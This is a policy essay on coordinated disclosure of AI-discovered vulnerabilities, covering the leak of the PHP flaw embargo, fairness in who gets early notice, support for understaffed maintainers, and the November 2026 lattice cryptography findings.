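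The maintainers make the final decision, and they should, because they answer for the software and OpenAI has its own customers to please. But a maintainer who has never dealt with a large hosting company can't easily judge whether it will keep a secret. The PHP team relied on its partners, OpenAI and Wiz, to reach such companies, so the partners probably had a lot of influence over the list.

Each recipient gets only what its work requires. This can range from network logs with signs of an attack, which help a company check for a past break-in, to a working exploit for testing a defence. In the PHP case, distributors received the patch. OpenAI acknowledges that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

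Governments come before the wider group of distributors in this order. For PHP, OpenAI and its partners contacted CISA, two White House bodies (the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Super Intelligence Force) and partners abroad. Governments can warn operators whom nobody else can reach, and dozens of agencies did so in October. But none of the three criteria covers whether a recipient might want to use the flaw. A government with an intelligence service could meet the criterion on protective role and still want a month of access to most of the world's web servers.

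OpenAI would reconsider the timetable if attackers used the flaws, if details leaked, if a public patch revealed them, or if slow progress on a fix made waiting more dangerous for users. It has also asked for advice on several questions, including how long embargoes should last and how to fix old versions. Another is whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to repair machines that they own or are authorised to manage but can no longer log in to. This could be the only way to fix some forgotten servers, but anyone who built a tool to do it would have a working exploit that could be run at scale, and would need to guard it accordingly.

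The PHP response occupied several full-time developers for ten weeks, including nights and weekends towards the end. OpenAI says it has found several other significant vulnerabilities and expects such findings to "increase sharply in the coming months".

### How the secret came out

The Foundation believes the embargo worked well until two days before the planned release on 22 October, but the news had already started to spread by then. The times below are in UTC, and the entries for 16 and 17 October come partly from Chainguard's account.

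| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | A researcher tells Chainguard that something is coming in PHP; Chainguard finds the flaw that night |
| 17 October | Chainguard receives the full details; around this date, Amazon records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers appear on forums and social media |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a demonstration video by mistake |
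| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare switches on its filters |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software images that contain the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Planned time of the rescheduled release |

The best-known leak was a post on Hacker News by a user called petecooper. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post gave the CVE numbers, the affected versions and the worst that an attacker could do. It also gave a severity score of 10.0, when the real score was 9.2. Petecooper apologised afterwards and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*, said they had not known about any embargo and had wanted to warn people who update PHP every four weeks. The information had come from a contact, and other users were leaking it too, so at least one person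 had probably shared it without mentioning the embargo.

The PHP team responded by announcing the release publicly and moving it from 22 to 21 October. Poireault treats the 21st as the original date, probably because the team's public notice gave only the new one. According to Constantin (2026), in *A structural failure*, the team didn't release the fix at once because distributors were still packaging it and many users would have had no easy way to update.

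The forum post revealed little more than OpenSSL's developers have deliberately published in their advance notices. But Chainguard says it found the same flaw in one night with only a hint that something was coming in PHP, a basic prompt, a frontier AI model and its own tools. If that account is accurate, the post gave every attacker with similar tools 23 hours to find the flaw before the fix, and a planned notice would have carried the same risk.

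Calif's video showed the firm's exploit working against real targets, and copies spread after Calif deleted it. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, quotes the Foundation as saying that the video "accelerated development" of attack code. The security team watched several attempts that evening, some of them fake, and didn't find one that worked. Dusch checked several of the circulating screenshots and found that those attacks worked only on a specially modified copy of PHP.

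In CERT/CC's example, a hundred parties each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking, so the risk of at least one leak is 10%. The PHP embargo was breached three times in under 17 hours. The breaches weren't independent, since Chainguard acted partly because of the earlier ones, and one case can't show the typical rate. But one in a thousand looks optimistic for the last days before a release, when many people have just learned of the flaw and everyone is busy.

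### Whether Chainguard was right to ship early

The Foundation accuses Chainguard of disregarding weeks of work by others. Like other distributors, Chainguard had received the patch in advance so that its users could update at the agreed time. Once it published its images, anyone could compare the old and new programs to look for the flaw while other PHP users were still waiting. Dusch told Barnes that it was hard to claim to be working on security "if you leave most of the people exposed".

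*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) presents Dan Lorenc's account from LinkedIn alongside a reply from Nils Adermann, a member of the Foundation's board. Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, apologised for adding to the maintainers' stress. He defended the decision on the grounds that his company had found and exploited the flaw with little effort, a lot was already public, and several security vendors in the disclosure group had confirmed attacks by Tuesday night. He argued that disclosure guidelines allow early release in such a case, and pointed out that anyone, not just customers, could download the fixed images.

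Two of these points are in dispute. Adermann says nobody had confirmed a working attack and that the vendors had reported only "people probing, trying to exploit". He also says Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team, while Lorenc says he notified the group immediately. Both could be right if Lorenc wrote to a channel the PHP team wasn't reading, but neither has said exactly who heard or when.

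Part of the disagreement is about what "exploitation" means. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, quotes a researcher at the security firm watchTowr who described exploitation in the wild but said nobody had yet succeeded. Cloudflare's chief technology officer also reported attacks. Krebs (2026), in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, wrote that experts said working exploits existed and attackers were already using the flaws. A vendor reading these reports on Tuesday night could have concluded in good faith that the embargo had failed.

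Later evidence gives Lorenc some support. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches. That was about three days before the forum post, so neither the post nor the video could have caused it. But Amazon recorded the attempt on decoy servers that it runs to attract attackers, so the attempt isn't evidence that anyone broke into a real website.

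Even so, shipping early was probably a mistake. The release was six hours away and Chainguard's images reach only a small part of the web, so shipping early added limited protection, while every other PHP user faced whatever risk came from publishing the fix. Barnes argues that if probing is enough to end an embargo, no embargo can last, because someone is always probing. The PHP team had publicly reserved the right to release early if attacks began. Lorenc could have sent the team his evidence and asked it to do so, so that everyone would get the fix at the same time.

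Cloudflare also acted before the release, but this was much less controversial. Its filters protected its customers' websites without giving outsiders a copy of the fix, and the PHP team had planned for filters to come first. An embargo agreement could list which defences participants may switch on early and which have to wait.

### Offline sites, attempted attacks and old versions

For most of a day, operators knew a dangerous flaw existed but had no fix to install. Dozens of government agencies told them to prepare. CERT-EU, which protects the European Union's own institutions, suggested disconnecting exposed applications if they couldn't be patched immediately. Hundreds of websites went offline, including government sites in several countries and some of Nintendo's services. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) also lists certain Wikipedia services and 4chan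 among them.

These outages were a real downside of the leak, but some would have happened anyway, because many operators take a service down while they install an urgent fix. Sites that were offline on Wednesday morning also couldn't be hacked. According to InfoQ, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell whether it had arrived.

The official patches covered only version 8.2 and later, while the flaws went back to version 5.4. Estimates of how many servers this leaves exposed depend on the method of counting. VirusTotal, a Google service that analyses malicious files and websites, identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them, or 15%, were openly using versions that the project no longer supports. The 15% is a minimum because servers can hide their version. It also counts addresses rather than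 websites, and one address can host many websites or none that matter. A researcher at the security firm Detectify estimated that roughly half of websites used versions too old for the patches. Cisco's Talos security group estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

Some of those systems may have received a fix from a distributor, since the PHP team had helped prepare fixes for old versions. Those fixes only reach people who still install updates. The Detectify researcher worried about forgotten, unmonitored systems, such as an old marketing site or a device with PHP built in.

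Two days after the release, the PHP team published an advisory about another flaw, in a related feature, and recommended switching that feature off until the next regular update. Dusch considered this flaw less serious because an attack needed very particular conditions, and anyone who had followed all of Wednesday's advice was already safe. In *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*, Arghire (2026) described it as a way to run code remotely and reported on 19 November that the fix was still on its way. Operators who had patched on 21 October but not changed the setting were therefore exposed to a public flaw for about four weeks.

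### How much damage the embargo prevented

The first assessments were mixed. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, wrote on release day that the process had in some ways been a model of cooperation but had broken down "at the moment of truth". Nine days later, Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, concluded that the embargo had largely held and that coordinated disclosure had worked. The mass hacking he had expected did not happen, but he added that "we got lucky" because the flaws were hard to exploit.

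Because of the preparation, patches existed for every supported version when the details became public, distributors had nearly finished packaging them, and Cloudflare's filters were running. None of that would have been ready if Calif had published in August. Moving the release forward by one day also seems a sensible response to the leak, because it gave distributors some time to finish while shortening the period in which attackers knew about the flaw and operators couldn't fix it.

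Control of information failed in the last week. Participants gave hints to people outside the group, at least one outsider heard the news without being told it was secret, and one of the original finders published its own demonstration. Most of this was careless, not malicious, and simple precautions could have prevented some of it. Calif didn't need to have a finished video accessible from its social media accounts two days before release. Anyone who passed on the CVE numbers could have included the release date and the word "embargoed" in the same message.

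The number of attacks the embargo prevented is much harder to estimate. The lack of mass hacking has at least four possible explanations: the filters and patches stopped the attacks, thousands of the most attractive targets had gone offline or updated within hours, attackers couldn't build a working exploit in time, or some attackers succeeded and stayed hidden. Wiz expected attackers to install hidden control panels on hacked servers, but a careful intruder might not use one for months, and Whittaker was writing only nine days after the release.

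The difficulty of the flaws is especially puzzling. Wiz described the attack as an exceptionally complex chain of steps, at the limit of what human researchers could manage without AI, but Chainguard says it found the flaw and built an exploit with little effort. Both accounts could be right if frontier models do most of the difficult work, in which case PHP may have been lucky mainly in who had access to such models in October. But Chainguard's staff are experts with their own tools, and a criminal with a cheap open model could still fail at what took them little effort. That difficulty will protect unpatched servers less as better models spread.

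We can't observe what would have happened in October without the embargo, but hosting companies could answer part of the question by comparing how often attackers broke into sites whose hosts had early notice with how often they broke into similar sites whose hosts heard on 21 October. The hosts that received early notice tend to be large and have better security teams, which could bias the comparison. Comparing customers of the same host, some behind a filter before the release and some not, would remove much of that problem. The result would also show whether small hosts lost much by hearing last.

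## Fair treatment of parties that cannot respond equally fast

A small web host that first heard about the PHP flaws on 21 October could download the same patch as a large one, but it probably had fewer people to install it. Maintainers and vendors also differ in how many people they have to respond. Early notice will mostly help the organisations that need help least if a finder ignores these differences, but trying to correct for them means that some of the people who hear early won't be able to use the warning.

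### Who can respond, and how fast

Some widely used software has very few maintainers. When Heartbleed became public in 2014, OpenSSL had one full-time developer. The compression library xz, which most Linux distributions include, had a single unpaid maintainer for years. An attacker spent about two years offering him help, became a co-maintainer and inserted a back door in 2024.

PHP was better off, because its Foundation could put three developers on one fix. People who maintain packages written in PHP often work alone. The PHP Foundation's guide for them includes a template reply to people who report flaws, with the line "I maintain this project in my spare time." The guide's example of a realistic promise is a first assessment within two weeks. Under Anthropic's new policy, two weeks would be nearly half the time before a severe flaw is published.

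Even a rich company can fall behind on patching. ProPublica viewed a recording of a mid-May 2026 meeting at which Microsoft engineers discussed how Claude Mythos Preview was finding bugs in the company's code faster than Microsoft could patch them. In April the model had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint alone. The SharePoint group planned to fix the critical ones first, reach the important ones in August and then start on about 300 moderate ones. The backlog was partly a choice, since former employees said Microsoft treats security fixes as a cost and would rather put its best engineers on new products.

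Microsoft has since sped up a great deal. Its October release carried 1,415 advisories, up from about 100 a month before June, according to Cisco Talos figures reported in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Libharrow's two volunteers could not increase their output fourteenfold in five months. But each advisory also makes work for operators. Attackers had used only one of the 1,415 flaws when the release came out. A large company has analysts to work out which fixes are urgent, while a small business may have one part-time administrator.

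The best figures on operators come from the credit-rating agency Moody's. *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (Moody's, 2026) covers about 9,500 organisations, which an affiliate scanned from the internet over two years. Half of the flaws that attackers were known to use were still visible 87 days after scans first detected them. The figure was 59 days for flaws used in ransomware and 107 days for flaws with no known attacks. Moody's published the 87-day and 107-day figures again in October, but Poireault (2026) notes in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* that the data dates from February, so the figures don't show how operators have coped with this year's surge.

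In another survey, the security firm Detectify looked at 1,293 companies and found that 86% to 97% of their open critical and high-severity flaws were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*). These percentages overstate the typical delay, because flaws that companies fix quickly drop out of the count while neglected ones accumulate.

Small organisations aren't always slower. In the Moody's data, organisations with a large internet presence fixed flaws about as fast as those with a small one, or faster. But those with a large presence were far more likely to have at least one old, exploited flaw. In an average month, 78% of the tenth with the largest presence had one, against 7% of the tenth with the smallest. An organisation with thousands of machines can easily miss one. Fewer than a third of regional and local governments in rich countries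 had such a flaw, while universities and colleges did worst. However, the sample included only organisations with credit ratings, so it leaves out most small firms and village councils.

There is less evidence about hospitals and poorer countries. WannaCry disrupted a third of England's hospital trusts eight weeks after Microsoft had released a fix. Hospitals, like factories, have to test each update thoroughly, wait for a maintenance period and sometimes find that no update exists for an old machine. Moody's compares only rich regions, but even these differ widely. In Japan, 85% of non-financial companies had an old, exploited flaw, against 41% of financial institutions. Organisations in poorer countries probably do worse on average because they keep old equipment for longer, but Japan's figures show that national wealth is a poor guide.

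Small firms used to have some protection because they were seldom worth a skilled attacker's time. Moody's analysts expect that to change as AI makes attacks cheaper.

### Four ways to order notice

Suppose libharrow's maintainers have written the fix, and five other parties could now benefit from a warning. All the numbers are illustrative, and the number of security staff is a crude measure of how well each party can protect itself.

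| Party | Harm that early notice would prevent | Work needed | Security staff | Place by harm | Place by time needed | Place by weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large distributor | 10 units | 3 days | 40 | 1st | 4th | 4th |
| Hosting company | 3 units | 1 day | 15 | 2nd | 5th | 3rd |
| Bank | 1 unit | 20 days | 60 | 3rd | 1st | 5th |
| Small distributor | 0.2 units | 5 days | 1 volunteer | 4th | 3rd | 2nd |
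| Clinic | 0.1 units | 10 days | None | 5th | 2nd | 1st |

The first principle is to first tell whoever can prevent the most harm. It uses the inclusion rule for embargoes to decide the order in which parties are told, and for a single flaw it does the most good. But if finders apply it to 50 flaws a year, the clinic is told last 50 times, and its patients bear more of the risk each time. Finders can also measure harm too narrowly, for example by counting customers or lost revenue and missing a cancelled operation.

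The second principle is equal notice for everyone affected. Telling everyone early lets thousands of people in on the secret, so it probably won't last. Waiting until release day to tell everyone keeps the secret safer, but leaves those who can't respond quickly less protected. In April 2026 the makers of cPanel, a program that web hosts use to manage customers' sites, announced a flaw that let attackers in without a password. The web-hosting security specialist rfxn began sending out filters within three hours, before the patched version was available. A working exploit was public 27 hours after the announcement. In that time, a host with engineers on call could do far more to protect itself than one whose only administrator was on holiday.

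Equal notice works better within a group of similar parties. Libharrow's three large distributors should hear about a flaw on the same day, and so should any two hosting companies that can do the same work. This limits favouritism without requiring that everyone be told.

The bank can't test a package that its distributor hasn't built yet, so it can't go first, even though the third principle gives priority to those who need longest. That priority seems fair because five days' warning is too short for 20 days of testing, but giving the bank the full 20 days once the package is built would keep every other user waiting. With five days' notice, the large distributor and the hosting company finish before release, and the small distributor finishes on the day. The bank gets the finished package only two days before release, so it is still exposed for 18 days afterwards. *71% of vulnerability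 exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests that most attacks would begin while the bank was still testing, with or without the five days' notice. Slow parties therefore gain more from a quick mitigation, such as switching off archive uploads, than from a slightly earlier patch.

Giving slow parties priority could also reward neglect. Openwall instead admits only distributors that have shipped fixes promptly. A finder can reasonably ask why a party is slow. A hospital that must check that a scanner still works after an update has a better claim to extra time than a company that updates its servers once a quarter out of habit.

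The fourth principle is to favour those least able to protect themselves. The clinic would come first under this principle, but a secret warning would do little good because the clinic has nobody who could act on it. The finder can instead apply the principle by counting harm to weak parties more heavily when deciding which stronger ones to tell. Suppose two hosting companies want advance notice and the finder can give it to only one. Telling the first would prevent 3 units of harm, all to companies with their own security teams. Telling the second would prevent 2 units, all to clinics and schools. If harm to those who can't defend themselves counts double, the second company's 2 units count as 4, so it should get the notice.

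Nobody can derive the right weight from data, so finders should publish the weight they use before a case comes up. Otherwise they could pick whichever number favours a friend or customer.

For libharrow, a mixture of these principles looks better than any one of them. The large distributors would hear first because so many others wait for their packages. Small distributors would hear early enough to finish by release day, which is five days ahead by these numbers. Hosting companies with the weakest customers would hear before those with the strongest. The bank and the clinic would get a public notice with simple instructions for staying safe until they can update.

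### Whether large providers protect everyone else

A finder who applied the harm principle strictly might tell only a few large companies about a flaw. The usual defence is that this also protects smaller organisations. If a large provider filters out the attack, its small customers are safe even if they never hear of the flaw.

In July 2026, attackers began using a flaw in WordPress about 90 minutes after the developers released a fix. A web host's newsletter, The Fusioned Changelog, reports that the supplier of its security software sent new filters to nearly all of its servers within about 12 hours. The filters blocked more than 29 million attempts without customers having to do anything. However, many of those attempts would have failed anyway because the targeted sites had already updated, and the filters arrived up to ten hours after the first attacks.

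Other customers lack this protection. InstaWP, which hosts WordPress sites where developers test their work, says filters at the edge of its network could not stop attacks on wp2shell, a flaw in stock WordPress. The attacks came through an interface that programs use to talk to WordPress. Like many hosts, InstaWP lets that traffic through without close inspection to avoid blocking legitimate requests. Most of its sites were also running vulnerable versions, because developers deliberately keep old ones for testing.

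A provider also needs enough warning. When several flaws in React and Next.js, two popular tools for building websites, became public in 2026, Cloudflare reported in *WAF and framework adapter mitigations for React and Next.js vulnerabilities* that it had received minimal notice. It was still investigating whether it could filter attacks on three of the serious flaws without breaking customers' applications. This is a good reason to tell large providers early, but it also shows that their customers can't count on a filter for every flaw.

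The PHP flaws left a similar gap. On 22 October, Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked so far (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). Less than a week later, Corvin (2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*) reported that hackers linked to China had used the flaws against targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. Firewalls seldom have web filters in front of them, and their owners usually have to wait for the manufacturer to supply a fix. Twenty-four is few compared with millions of websites, but one victim was a network linked to the American government.

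Giving only large companies early notice also puts their smaller competitors at a disadvantage. A small host that always hears last will have more break-ins, and some of its customers will move to a larger rival. The rival then protects more people, which strengthens its claim to early notice next time. Customers may be safer after moving, but a single mistake by the large provider could then affect all of them at once.

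The defence holds for many ordinary websites, but a finder should check it before giving a provider early notice on the grounds that this protects small customers. The finder can ask whether customers on the cheapest plan will get the filter, and whether it will be on by default. A provider that plans to sell the protection as an extra has a much weaker claim to early notice.

### Commercial advantage

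A company that learns of a flaw early can advertise that its customers were safe before anyone else's, and win business from rivals that weren't told. On the day of the PHP release, Cloudflare (2026) published a blog post at 13:56 UTC, four minutes before the planned release time, announcing that it had deployed protections by default before public disclosure. The post was useful to customers who wanted to know whether they were safe, but it was also an advertisement that a rival without early notice could not match.

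Fastly, which competes with Cloudflare, responded with an article arguing that premature mitigations can expose a flaw and that customers need control over fixes. The first point is reasonable, because attackers can test a filter to learn what it blocks. But the PHP team had planned for filters to come before the patch. Fastly has itself benefited from early notice. On the evening of 1 December 2025, Vercel, the company behind Next.js, warned Fastly about a severe flaw in React that became public two days later. Fastly prepared defences for its customers and put other companies in touch with Vercel. That was generous, since some of them may have been competitors, but it also meant a company could get early notice because it had a contact at Fastly.

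People who learn of a flaw early can also trade on it. In 2016 the security company MedSec found flaws in heart devices made by St. Jude Medical and took them to an investment firm, which bet against St. Jude's shares before publishing. In November 2017, five months after Intel learned of Meltdown, its chief executive sold about $39 million of shares. Intel said the sale was unrelated. Insider-trading laws cover some cases like these, but they were written for a company's own staff and advisers. An embargo agreement could forbid participants to trade shares of any affected company until publication.

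Three other rules could limit the advantage.

If a coordinator publishes in advance what a hosting company must do to qualify, a small host can apply, and a rejected one can see why. Openwall already does this for distributors. Criteria don't help much if only large companies can meet them, so a coordinator should be wary of requiring, for example, a round-the-clock security team.

When an embargo ends, the coordinator could publish a list of the organisations that were told about the flaw early, with the date and reason for each. In the Heartbleed case, such a list would have made it obvious that web-delivery companies heard before most distributors. It would also show attackers which companies to break into next time, although most of the large ones are easy to guess. Leaving out the names of individual staff would reduce that risk.

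A ban on marketing before release stops a company from hinting at a flaw to attract attention, and is worth having for secrecy alone. It does little for fairness, because a company with a week's notice can have its advertisement ready when the ban ends, while its rivals are still reading the advisory.

A stronger rule would make participants share their defences. Any company that wrote a filter for libharrow during the embargo would have to publish it at release, so a small host could use it the same day. The company would still protect its own customers first, but its lead would last hours instead of days. Companies might object that they had paid for the work. If they got no advantage, some might stop lending engineers to help volunteers, and the PHP response depended on that kind of help.

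These rules are hardest to enforce against the companies that protect the most people. A coordinator can exclude a small security vendor from the next embargo for breaking a rule, but excluding a provider that protects millions of websites would harm the websites' visitors, and the provider knows this.

### Raising capacity instead of changing the order

Whatever order a finder notifies parties in, someone hears last. Helping slow parties respond faster avoids some of the conflict over that order, because it shortens the embargo for everyone.

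#### Reviewed reports and tested patches

When OpenAI launched Patch the Planet in June 2026, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits were working full-time with OpenAI's models on 19 open-source projects. The engineers reproduced each finding, removed duplicates, corrected severity ratings and wrote patches in the form the maintainers preferred. The maintainers decided which patches to accept and how to handle disclosure, and they also received free access to some of OpenAI's tools.

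By then the programme had found hundreds of security issues, and the projects had merged dozens of its patches. More than 30 projects had signed up, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery*. Even with this much help, finding flaws was faster than fixing them, though these are early figures from the company that runs the programme. PHP, which joined later, is a more convincing success, because the programme uncovered the practical attack and then supplied people and contacts for the response.

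In less than a day, the engineers also used a model to build a system that automatically tests one project with malformed input. Trail of Bits estimates that this work would normally take several weeks. The project can keep using such a system after the engineers leave, but its maintainers will have to deal with whatever it finds.

Patch the Planet's main limit is its reach. Anthropic has reported flaws to 680 projects, about twenty times as many as had joined Patch the Planet in June. The early participants included curl, Python and the Go language, which are important but also well known. A project like libharrow would have to apply, and its volunteers might not have heard of the programme. The engineers also check every finding by hand, which restricts how many projects they can take on.

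OpenAI's automated tools cover far more code. SecurityWeek reports that human reviewers had confirmed more than 70,000 fixes from one of them, Codex Security, across over 30,000 codebases since March. That count isn't limited to understaffed projects, and it doesn't measure how many fixes reached users.

#### Money and shared staff

A patch still needs someone who knows the code well enough to judge it. Paying maintainers addresses this need directly, but fixes can still take weeks. After the PHP Foundation's developers dropped their other work, they took ten weeks to produce a fix that had stalled for well over a year.

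Anthropic launched Project Glasswing with a pledge of $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in credits for using its model. Split equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws, the donations would come to less than $6,000 each, enough for a few weeks of a developer's time. The organisations can do better by concentrating the money on the projects in most trouble, but the donations still look small beside the work that the reports create. The credits can pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but not for the maintainer's time to review them.

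Money from an AI company also creates a conflict of interest if the same company sets the deadlines. A maintainer who depends on that money may hesitate to reject the company's reports or ask for more time. Paying through an independent foundation reduces this problem.

Small projects can also share specialists. The PHP Foundation runs a team that helps PHP maintainers. It checks reports, builds safe demonstrations of flaws, offers a second opinion when a maintainer and a finder disagree, and takes over when poor AI-generated reports flood in. For two volunteers who see a serious flaw once every few years, this is probably more useful than a small grant. The help also comes from people they can identify, which matters after the xz attack.

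#### Automatic updates

The most useful help for operators with no security staff is a fix that installs automatically. The WordPress developers forced automatic updates for the July flaw, and Fusioned then looked at its customers' versions to check whether the updates had worked. That was sensible, given how soon the attacks began.

Since version 2.9, Composer, the standard tool for installing PHP packages, has refused by default to select any version that a published security notice lists as vulnerable. This protects developers who never read the notice. However, Composer runs the check when someone adds, removes or updates packages, so a website whose packages nobody changes keeps the vulnerable copy.

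Automatic protection also spreads mistakes. In April 2026 GitHub changed the range of affected versions in a notice about PHPUnit, a testing tool. Composer then blocked every older version, including a whole series that had never had the flaw. Failures to block a vulnerable version are slower to notice. GitHub can take days or weeks to review a new notice, and until then Composer keeps offering the vulnerable version unless the maintainer also files the notice in a second database. Libharrow's volunteers would need someone to tell them about that step.

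#### Unsupported versions

Operators on old versions are the hardest to help. After the cPanel flaw, the company released fixes for many versions, including the only one available for servers on two ageing operating systems. It later added a fix for a version it had first left out. According to rfxn, six other versions still had no fix that operators could install in place.

AI reduces the work of adapting a fix to old code. The finder of the libharrow flaw could ask a model to patch the five most common unsupported versions and have a distributor test the results. Releasing these patches with the main one would be best, because attackers can learn from the main one how to break the old versions too. Testing the patches would take longer than writing them, since few people still know how the old versions behave.

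The patches also have to reach machines whose owners stopped installing updates years ago. If the clinic's copy of libharrow is inside an X-ray machine, only the manufacturer may be able to replace it. A finder who wants to protect the clinic should identify the manufacturers of such machines and tell them early.

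## Cryptographic discoveries that no quick patch can fix

The manufacturer of the clinic's X-ray machine can install a fix for libharrow once somebody has written one. But if the weakness is in an encryption method, there may be nothing to patch, because the code does what the standard requires and the mathematics behind the standard is weaker than people thought.

Most secure connections start with public-key cryptography. It lets two computers agree on a secret key while others listen, and it lets a computer check a digital signature, which shows who sent a message or published a program. Each method relies on a mathematical problem that is easy to compute in one direction but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. RSA relies on the difficulty of factoring a huge number into primes, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a problem about points on a curve. A large quantum computer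 could solve both, though nobody has built one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American civilian standards, has therefore published standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to resist such a machine. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

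### Why a weak method is worse than a bug

Suppose libharrow's distributors sign their packages with an elliptic-curve method that turns out to be weak. Neither the two volunteers nor any single vendor can repair it. Each distributor needs new signing keys, and every machine needs software that can verify the new signatures before distributors can stop using the old ones. Some devices have the old method built into their hardware. NIST calls the ability to replace algorithms without interrupting a system's work "crypto agility", and acknowledges that the move to post-quantum methods has exposed significant challenges. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), an executive order from June 2026 gives American agencies until 2035 to finish that move, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems of 2030 for agreeing on keys and 2031 for signatures. Larger keys can sometimes give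 defenders more time during a transition.

Replacement also can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted traffic now to read once they are able to. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years until an operator has switched methods, and *z* the years until an attacker can break the old one. Data sent just before the switch is at risk if

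*x* + *y* > *z*

If the clinic's records must stay private for 20 years and the switch takes four, the old method must stay secure for 24 years. Signatures are less urgent in this respect because a forgery does harm only while people still trust the old method. That may be why the American deadline for signatures is a year later.

Knowing that a weakness exists also helps an attacker more in cryptography than in most software. AI agents can sometimes find a software bug from a rumour of it, but they still have to search the code. Only a handful of public-key methods are in wide use, so a rumour about one of them gives an attacker a narrow target. And a mathematician who might have given up after a month has good reason to continue if they know others have succeeded.

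An embargo on such a weakness would have to last for years. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 0.012 a month, a secret has a 56% chance of lasting four years if nobody leaks it. At 0.14, the rate for Android flaws in their first month, the chance is about one in 800. Neither rate comes from cryptography, where far fewer people used to look for flaws, but the difference shows how much an embargo's chances depend on whether AI has made rediscovery common.

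### The lattice results of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, Anthropic showed several outside cryptographers results about lattices that an internal version of Claude had found. The company also told the US government before it published four papers on 30 November, with proofs that anyone can check by computer. Three support the security of lattice methods, while the fourth describes a new quantum attack on the kind of lattice that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

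The cryptographers had formed a panel called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which published its assessment the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that the attack matters for how its cost grows. These lattices consist of several blocks, each of size *n*. If the number of blocks stays fixed, the cost of the attack is roughly

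*n*^(*c* × log *n*)

where *c* is a constant. If *c* were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, doubling *n* from 256 to 512 would raise the cost from 2^64 steps to 2^81. The cost of an attack that takes 2^*n* steps would rise from 2^256 to 2^512. The new attack therefore gains a huge advantage when the blocks are large enough.

The real standards keep *n* at 256 and add more blocks, rather than larger ones, to increase security. At their smallest settings, the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks that are already impractical. CIRG calls this scale "galactic". It expects researchers to improve the attack soon, but can't say whether any improvement will reduce the work needed to break the standards.

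The panel recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, since a quantum computer could break today's methods with far fewer resources than this attack needs. It also advised using the highest security level each application can support, combining methods that rest on different mathematics, and designing systems so operators can replace a method quickly. Britain's NCSC agreed that the standards were safe, saying an attack would need resources "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer" (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

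#### Criticism of the announcement

Most of the criticism was about the publicity. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) recounts two weeks of rumours, including false claims that someone had broken RSA. Walsh (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s AI encryption scare was a PR stunt. It didn’t break anything* that security staff had to drop other work to answer questions from journalists and customers. Anthropic's shares rose by more than 15% on the day of the announcement, according to *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets* (Tangermann, 2026). The rise shows why a lab's investors might welcome such rumours, though not that the company started them.

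Tangermann also cites an engineer's objection that nobody can test the weakness without a quantum computer. Running the attack does require one, but people can check a proof about the computing resources it needs without running it.

The precautions caused part of the trouble. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) points out that CIRG's website appeared shortly before the results, with a list of eminent cryptographers and a promise of a statement. People took the panel's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. She thinks everyone should have waited for the papers, which is reasonable advice, but few people will follow it. If a standing panel also reviewed minor results, its activity would no longer signal an emergency.

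Apart from the rumours, this disclosure went well. Attackers could not use the results, so the case for a long embargo was weak. Two weeks was enough for experts to prepare an assessment that the public could read alongside the papers.

### The discoveries that remain secret

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced in a joint statement on a separate matter that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The NSA and its partners judged, in consultation with those companies, that recent AI advances were not "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. They did not name the companies, the methods or the discoveries.

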